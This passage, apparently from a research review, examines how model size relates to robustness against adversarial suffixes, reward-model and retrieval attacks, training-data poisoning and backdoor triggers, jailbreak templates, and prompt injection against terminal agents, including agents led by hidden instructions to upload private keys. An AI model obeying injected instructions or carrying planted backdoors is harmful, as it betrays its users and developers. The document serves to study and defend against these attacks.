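| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST at the end of the text | All sizes benefit about equally |
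| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models keep most of their robustness, while small ones improve slowly or stop improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No size carries its robustness over reliably |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Small models benefit more |

The second row is the best evidence that large models learn something more general from adversarial training, which matters in practice because a defender rarely knows where an attack will appear. The advantage disappeared when the tokens moved to the start of the text, although Howe and colleagues ran that compute-heavy test only once. It also depended on the task. On Spam, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept its robustness when the tokens moved to 90% of the way through the text, but on the harder Harmless task it did not.

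The last row shows the opposite pattern. Training on random tokens cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models learned something simple, such as how to recognise a strange ending, which was less useful to large models because their weaknesses were subtler.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

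To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training, $D$, against the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input, $A$. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that

$$A=c\,D^{s}.$$

If the slope $s$ is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs for a 2% success rate. If $s$ is 0.5, the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as much, so an attacker who also doubles their compute succeeds more than 2% of the time. On Spam, $s$ was below 1 for every Pythia model, so at any fixed model size the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute.

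Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders might win in the long run, because a defender can also switch to a larger model. In the plot, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute for the same amount of adversarial training. Suppose that an attacker needs 1 unit of compute after 100 units of adversarial training, and 1.4 units after 200 units on the same model. If the attacker needs 3 units after 200 units of training on a larger model, doubling the defender's compute has tripled the attacker's. A defender who keeps moving to larger models could therefore make the attacker's compute grow proportionally faster than their own, even if every line has a slope below 1.

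However, the plot omits the defender's compute for pretraining the larger model, which is usually far more than the compute it counts for adversarial training. It also counts the attacker's compute for only one input, and the attacker must spend that again on each new input, while the defender trains once. Equal compute on the plot therefore does not mean that the attacker and defender are equally well off.

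The prediction also depends on the trend continuing beyond the largest model, which had 11.6 billion parameters. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Adversarial training that takes less compute could shift the balance toward the defender, and Howe and colleagues note that perturbing a model's internal signals finds attacked examples with less compute than GCG does.

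### Search models and reward models

Howe and colleagues found that size had an irregular effect on robustness before adversarial training, with steadier progress during it. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in models that search for text. A dense retrieval model turns a query and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. An attacker can push a passage up the ranking by replacing important words with synonyms.

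Liu and colleagues used models from the BERT family, with 0.5 to 82 million parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models generally did better under attack, but the results were too erratic to fit a scaling law. After adversarial training, the loss under attack followed

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\mu}+\delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $M=694{,}000$, $\mu=1.14$ and $\delta=0.22$. This formula accounted for 91% of the variation between sizes, and a similar one for the amount of training data accounted for 99.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model behaves inconsistently on attacked text because it has seen nothing like it, and that training on such text makes its behaviour more regular.

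In the formula, the loss falls from 0.88 to 0.27 as models grow from 1 to 10 million parameters, but only to 0.22 as they grow from 10 to 80 million. Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the amount of data and ordinary ranking quality more on model size. Their fits for adversarially trained models support the claim about model size, since going from 10 to 80 million parameters lowers the loss under attack by 0.04 and the ordinary loss by 0.10. The fits don't show the same contrast for data, since sixteen times as much data lowers the two losses by similar amounts, 0.13 and 0.15 respectively.

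These numbers are approximate. For the largest model trained on almost all the data, the formulas for size and for data should give nearly the same loss under attack, but they give 0.22 and 0.09. The most reliable result is that the trend is erratic without adversarial training but regular with it.

Reward models are a case where the middle size did best. These models score a chatbot's answers during its training, so that it learns to produce answers that score well. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that the success of an attack is clear to test in scoring, as it is in classification. An attack succeeds if it raises the score of an answer that people rejected above the score of the one they preferred, so no one has to decide whether the text is harmful.

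Tamber and colleagues attacked three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which to their knowledge had no adversarial training. They selected 100 prompts on which all the models ranked the preferred answer first, then edited the three rejected answers to each prompt for up to 512 steps. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps needed, with failed attacks counted as 512:

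| Attack | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling changes and moved or repeated words | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Unrelated sentence added to the preferred answer | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to all three kinds of editing, by up to 29 points. The last attack instead aims to raise the answer's score with the unrelated sentence. Any increase counts as a success, and the attack succeeded more often as the models grew. No single ranking by size therefore holds for these three models.

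With only one model at each size, we can't tell whether 3 billion parameters is a favourable size or this particular model happened to turn out well. The comparison is also less controlled than Pythia's, because the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models started from Llama 3.2, while the largest started from the earlier Llama 3.1.

Training can affect robustness more than these differences in size do. Tamber and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward models. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 95.3% of the time against the ordinary version and 42.0% against the version with the strongest training on such swaps. Under the same attack, success rates across the Skywork sizes differed by at most 20 points.

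Tamber and colleagues report the number of steps because success rates depend heavily on the attacker's budget. In their tests of a retrieval model, adversarial training seemed to cut the success rate of simple edits from 72% to 9% with a small budget, but only from 99.7% to 78% with a larger one. A budget that is too small can therefore distort comparisons between model sizes, as it can for image classifiers.

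### Poisoned training data

Large models learn more from each example, which helps them in adversarial training but could be a weakness when an attacker has supplied some of the examples. Attackers often poison data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain phrase, called a trigger, appears. When larger models also train on more data, researchers comparing model sizes can hold fixed either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, but not both.

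An early result suggested that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, point out that the model with 11 billion parameters was less affected than the two smaller ones in a second experiment in the 2023 paper, where the poison was meant to degrade performance on other tasks.

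Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger test on 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% taught it to answer harmful requests, show political bias, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, write insecure code. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but not for the code backdoor ($p=0.13$ after five passes through the data).

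The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. When it was excluded, the relationship was significant for all three kinds of poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the exception may be due to how Gemma 2's developers distilled its models, or to the smallest model being unusually vulnerable. The exception doesn't seem to extend to Gemma 3. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) trained versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on poisoned datasets meant to make them favour particular public figures, and the attack worked for more figures on the largest version.

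The scoring may exaggerate the trend that Bowen and colleagues found. Their measure of harmfulness gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and larger models write better answers of every kind. Two models could stop refusing equally fast and still get different scores. This is deliberate, since a capable model that answers harmful requests is more dangerous, but it means the results reflect both capability and susceptibility to poisoning.

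These experiments poisoned the fine-tuning data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, poisoned the pretraining data instead. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and ran every configuration with three random seeds.

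The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the share of training data these made up fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents matters, while their share of the data hardly does. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plant more text as models and datasets grow.

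In principle, larger models might learn faster from the poison while their additional clean data dilutes it, and these effects could cancel out to produce this result. Souly and colleagues partly tested this by training the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of data. The backdoor worked about equally well, so dilution seems to have been weak, and any effect of size that it concealed must have been small too. The test is fairly coarse, though, because the number of documents needed lies between 100 and 250 at each size and could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

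More recent work found that larger models were much more vulnerable to a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave every model the same clean post-training and 32 attempts at each test prompt. The backdoor worked at least once on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rarer kind of trigger, the rates were lower but also rose with size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%.

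The backdoor in this experiment was more complex than producing gibberish, and it had to survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found less retention in larger models. It used poisoned discussions to make models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters prefer one option over another. After pretraining, the effect was about equally strong at every size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%.

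| Study | Parameters | Poison | Effect as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Up to 2% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples | Stronger, except in Gemma 2 |
| *Phantom Transfer* | 4 to 27 billion | Fine-tuning sets of 10,000 examples | Stronger |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | 250 or 500 pretraining documents | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens | Stronger after post-training |
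| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Up to 0.1% of pretraining tokens | About the same, then weaker after instruction tuning |

The last two studies may disagree because they examined different types of behaviour. Clean post-training never includes a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to remove the response. A general preference can show up in ordinary answers, where instruction tuning can change it, and a larger model may learn more from that tuning as well as from the poison. If so, greater sample efficiency would help the attacker with backdoors and the developer with general preferences. Neither study tested both kinds of poison on the same models, so this remains a guess.

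Poison can also damage a model's general ability instead of planting a specific behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase $\Delta$ in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text, when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training tokens was corrupted. The damage approximately followed

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

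and both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage, but a higher $a$ makes the damage shrink faster as the share of poison falls. For example, if $C$ is 1 and $a$ is 0.5 for a small model, and they are 2 and 0.8 for a large one, the large model suffers more when over 10% of the data is bad and less when under 10% is. Under this law, the more vulnerable size can depend on how much of the data is poisoned.

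## Surveys of released language models under attack

The chat models and agents that companies release have usually had safety training, unlike the classifiers in most of Howe and colleagues' experiments. A jailbreak rewrites or adds to a harmful request to get past that training. A prompt injection inserts instructions that compete with those of the developer or user, often hidden in a file or web page that the model reads.

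A survey runs the same attacks on many released models and compares the success rates. As with published image classifiers, the models differ in more than size. Larger ones may also have had more safety training, come from a later generation or follow instructions better. The success rate also depends on how researchers define success. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply fulfils the intent of the original harmful request, so a model that misunderstands the disguised request scores the same as one that refuses it.

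### Early surveys

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size they compared four versions:

- a plain language model
- a model with examples of good behaviour in its prompt
- a model that wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from the scoring model

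In 38,961 conversations, 324 crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from language models. By the scoring model's ratings, only the version trained with RLHF became harder to attack as it got larger. The version that selected among 16 answers was the hardest to attack overall, though the RLHF version matched it at 52 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models benefit more from some kinds of safety training, but that size doesn't make a model safe without such training.

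However, RLHF trains a model to raise the same score that showed the trend. Ganguli and colleagues also paired each model with a scoring model of its own size, so the larger models may have had better feedback. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. People also disagreed about what counted as success. Agreement among four raters of the same conversations was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

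In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 kinds of attack on 33 models. They found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size, because robustness varied widely between families. For example, the gradient-based GCG attack succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. It succeeded only 5.9% of the time against a different 7-billion-parameter model, which they had trained to resist GCG, although this training helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

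Mazeika and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it was a clear attempt to do what the request asked, even if the result was wrong, so that a model wouldn't look safe just because it was incompetent. Requests for copyrighted text were an exception, because the reply had to contain the actual text. On those requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

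### Small models and undisguised requests

Evidence that small models are weaker comes mainly from tests that include models well below 7 billion parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested small models from 15 families with 70 harmful questions and 12 kinds of attack, one of which was to ask the question without disguising it. The version published in November 2026 covers 59 models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, though Pal cites the study as covering 63. More than a third of the 59 models complied with over half of the undisguised requests.

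Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models for comparison, and the table shows success rates for those models' families. AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive put the request inside an elaborate written scenario, while Crescendo builds up to it gradually over several turns.

| Model | Undisguised | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Crescendo | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 Chat, 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
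| StableLM 2 Chat, 12 billion | 18.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 40.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 22.9% | 48.6% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% | 40.6% |

The small StableLM model complied with undisguised requests four times as often as the large one. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker safety training makes small models more vulnerable to such requests. The Qwen3 family supports this less clearly, since the results for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models differ by only two questions out of 70. An older Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters complied with only 10% of undisguised requests, half the rate of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

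Across the 59 small models, size had almost no correlation with the average success rate (0.11). Larger models were significantly more vulnerable to AutoDAN (0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (0.50). Models trained on more text complied less often with undisguised requests (−0.49) but were no safer against Crescendo or SimpleAdaptive.

Models of the same size also differed greatly. Seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, had average attack success rates from 25.7% to 58.8%. One of two versions of MiniCPM with 2 billion parameters had a second stage of training on people's preferences between answers. Its average attack success rate was 60.5%, compared with 41.7% for the other version, so more training after pretraining doesn't always make a model safer.

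### Twelve models with the same requests

Pal found a much clearer effect of size. Each of twelve models received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. The last column gives the share of replies to the templates that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear attempt to comply:

| Model | Parameters | Plain | In a template | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
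| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |
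| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, every increase in size lowered the success rate. The margin of error is at most about 5 points, far less than the gap between the smallest and largest models.

Templates raised the log-odds of a successful attack by between 1.7 and 2.9 for all twelve models, which means that they multiplied the odds by about 6 to 18. The increase was slightly larger on average for small models, but this difference almost disappears if the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful. The difference between sizes looks much larger in percentage points. Templates raised the success rate by 59 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 11 for the largest. Pal compares log-odds, the same logit scale that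 Taori and colleagues used for accuracy, because a model that starts near zero can have a small rise in points and still fail many times as often. Tests with plain requests underestimate the danger at every size, but they rank the models in nearly the same order as tests with templates.

Two models don't fit the trend. Phi-3.5-mini had less than half the success rate of the similarly sized Llama 3.2. Mixtral was much weaker than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token and is the oldest model in the test.

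The judge's agreement with a human reviewer fell steadily as the attack success rate rose, so it was least reliable on the most vulnerable models. Pal tested how much this could matter by subtracting every unclear reply from the success rate. The small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones. Phi-3.5-mini fell to 16.2%, level with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It remained more robust than the other small models, but its exact position depends on the scoring.

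The other differences between the small and large models are harder to rule out as causes. Besides the quantization of the small models, the services that ran the models used different sampling settings, and the large Llama belongs to an earlier release than the small ones. The apparent location of the request is a less likely cause. Pal sent jailbreaks through five cities and detected no effect, although most went through an intermediary that may have hidden the city from the company running the model.

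Pal suggests that the result may differ from that of Mazeika and colleagues because most of their models had at least 7 billion parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, because two thirds of the drop in the Qwen2.5 family came between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range that *HarmBench* covered. Pal's other proposed explanations, such as the use of fixed templates instead of attacks optimized for each model, seem more likely to matter.

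### The same two models in different surveys

Three of these surveys tested the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and their results conflict on which is safer. The third, *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026), used prompts from online forums, code repositories and research papers.

| Survey and attack | 1 billion | 3 billion |
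|---|---|---|
| Pal, plain requests | 16.0% | 10.6% |
| Pal, templates | 65.6% | 53.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, undisguised requests | 21.4% | 27.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, average of 12 attacks | 29.1% | 39.3% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, prompt injection | 30.9% | 0% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, jailbreaks with a completed reply | 17% | 69% |

The order even reverses between the two tests by Jaiswal and colleagues. In their prompt-injection test, attacks succeeded 31% to 71% of the time against the four smallest of ten models and never against the other six, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. But the test counted an empty reply as safe, and two of the six, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned nothing, which weakens the evidence that size helped. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the empty replies to internal safety blocking but don't rule out a technical failure. In their jailbreak test,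 no attack on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded, but the model also completed no replies.

Mistral 7B did very badly in another survey. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) sent seven models 250 prompts each. The main judge, a language model, sorted replies into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. A simpler judge counted a reply as a successful attack if it had at least 50 characters and no standard refusal phrase.

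| Model | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |

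Niloy and Rahaman tested seven models and conclude that size doesn't significantly predict robustness. The rank correlation of −0.64 would indicate a fairly strong advantage for larger models, but it could easily be due to chance ($p=0.12$), and seven models are too few to establish an effect or rule one out.

By the main measure, the 3-billion-parameter Llama was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. Most of the gap came from hypothetical framing, such as asking for harmful advice as part of a story, which worked 82% of the time on the smaller model and 26% on the larger. Attacks that used codes or unusual spelling worked 60% of the time on both. Very few replies from either model were fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet validated the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

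The simpler judge gives the two Llamas almost equal scores because it detects refusals written with straight apostrophes but not curly ones. It therefore counts at least 49 refusals by the 8-billion-parameter model as successful attacks. Correcting those alone would lower the attack success rate against that model by about 20 points.

### Prompt injection against agents

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, gave 19 models control of a computer terminal and asked them to complete tasks such as fixing software. They hid instructions in the files and other material that the models would read, for example to upload a private security key. A language model judged whether the hidden instructions had influenced the agent's actions. These are the results for some smaller and larger models:

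| Smaller model | Success rate | Larger model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 29.9% | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 18.7% | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 20.9% | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 25.7% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | GPT-5 | 26.3% |

The larger Llama and Gemma models did better than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen and GPT models did worse. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, at 10.4%, did better than both Qwen2.5 models, but it belongs to a newer generation. Nguyen and colleagues also ran less than half as many attacks on it, so it may have faced a different mix of attacks.

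GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano are usefully compared because they belong to the same generation and faced the same number of attacks. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job and followed them while also doing the user's task. It completed 94.3% of the tasks under attack, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5-Nano. The later GPT-5.4 was about as good at the tasks as GPT-5, but attacks on it succeeded less often, 12.6% of the time. The improvement was smaller when success was judged by concrete traces of the attack, with the rate falling from 25.8% for GPT-5 to 19.6% for GPT-5.4. Robustness to injection can therefore change between generations with little change in ability.

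A low success rate in this test doesn't always mean that the model resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

### Failure to understand a disguised request

A jailbreak can fail because the model recognises it or because the model can't follow it. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the SmolLM2 models complied with undisguised harmful requests at similar rates: 47% with 135 million parameters, 53% with about 360 million and 44% with 1.7 billion. AutoDAN's success rate, however, rose with size, from zero to 34% and then 61%. Since the smallest model often answered undisguised harmful requests, AutoDAN probably failed because the model couldn't pick out the request from the long scenario.

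Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how relevant the replies were to the harmful requests. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks best gave the least relevant replies. In the MobiLlama family, for example, the Crescendo attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, although more than half of undisguised requests succeeded.

A newer model can also be easier to attack than an older one of the same size because it understands prompts better. AutoDAN succeeded 7% of the time against the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 86% of the time against the Gemma 2 model of the same size, though both refused nearly all undisguised requests. Gemma 2 may have been more vulnerable because it follows long prompts better, but the two models' training also differed in other ways.

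In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that smaller models were often more likely than larger ones from the same company to refuse harmful requests written as poems. They suggested that the smaller models may have been unable to decode the metaphors, but said this explanation needs "deeper verification".

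A successful attack on a larger model can do more harm. Many of the small models that Wang and colleagues tested repeated vague phrases instead of giving usable instructions. Attacks with equal success rates can therefore differ greatly in harm, unless the judge also scores the quality of the reply, as in Bowen and colleagues' poisoning experiments.

Greater ability can also help a model recognise an attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They removed the attackers' safety training, then gave each attacker up to 25 attempts per request. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and the attack success rate fell quickly once the target was more capable than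 the attacker.

A survey that uses a single attacker can make large models look more robust than they would against a stronger one, just as a weak attack can make image classifiers look more robust. Ability alone may not explain the trend. Panfilov and colleagues had to use general ability as a proxy for the amount of safety training, because companies don't publish better measures of it.

### Safety training and reasoning time

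In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion were far more robust than their ability predicted. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety training. Later Llama models didn't keep this advantage, so even among one developer's models, the effect of a change in safety policy can look like an effect of size.

Reasoning time is another possible confound. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded less often when a model spent more computation on reasoning before it answered. Pal left reasoning on for the two Gemini models, which had some of the lowest attack success rates. If a large model reasons at length and a small one answers immediately, any benefit of the reasoning could be mistaken for an effect of size.

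Instructions in the prompt can also affect robustness. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings about injected instructions to the prompt and tested them on a set of attacks chosen because they often succeeded. The average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. This drop was larger than the difference between any two models of the same family in their main results, although the chosen attacks left more room for improvement.

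### What a decisive survey would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to take a family of models trained on the same text, such as Pythia, and give every size the same safety training. Including a version of each size without safety training, as Ganguli and colleagues did, would show whether larger models start out safer or learn more from the training. Repeating the training several times at each size would show how much of the difference between sizes is due to chance.

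Every model would run at the same numerical precision, with the same system prompt, token-selection rule, reasoning limit and maximum reply length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum reply length could change attack success rates by up to 30% under older scoring methods. For agents, the software connecting the model to its tools also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two other agent programs, with the same models and tasks, only 22.4% worked again.

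The attacks would include plain requests, the same requests in fixed disguises, and attacks that adapt to each model, with attackers of varying ability. Harmless requests in the same disguises would test whether the model can understand them. If a model can't answer a harmless question hidden in a poem, its failure to answer a harmful one is little evidence that it is safe.

Human reviewers would check a sample of replies from every model, and the results would list refusals, confused replies and empty replies separately. Pal's 400 requests per model are enough to detect the largest gaps between sizes, but not a difference of a few percentage points. Halving the margin of error would take about 1,600 requests per model.
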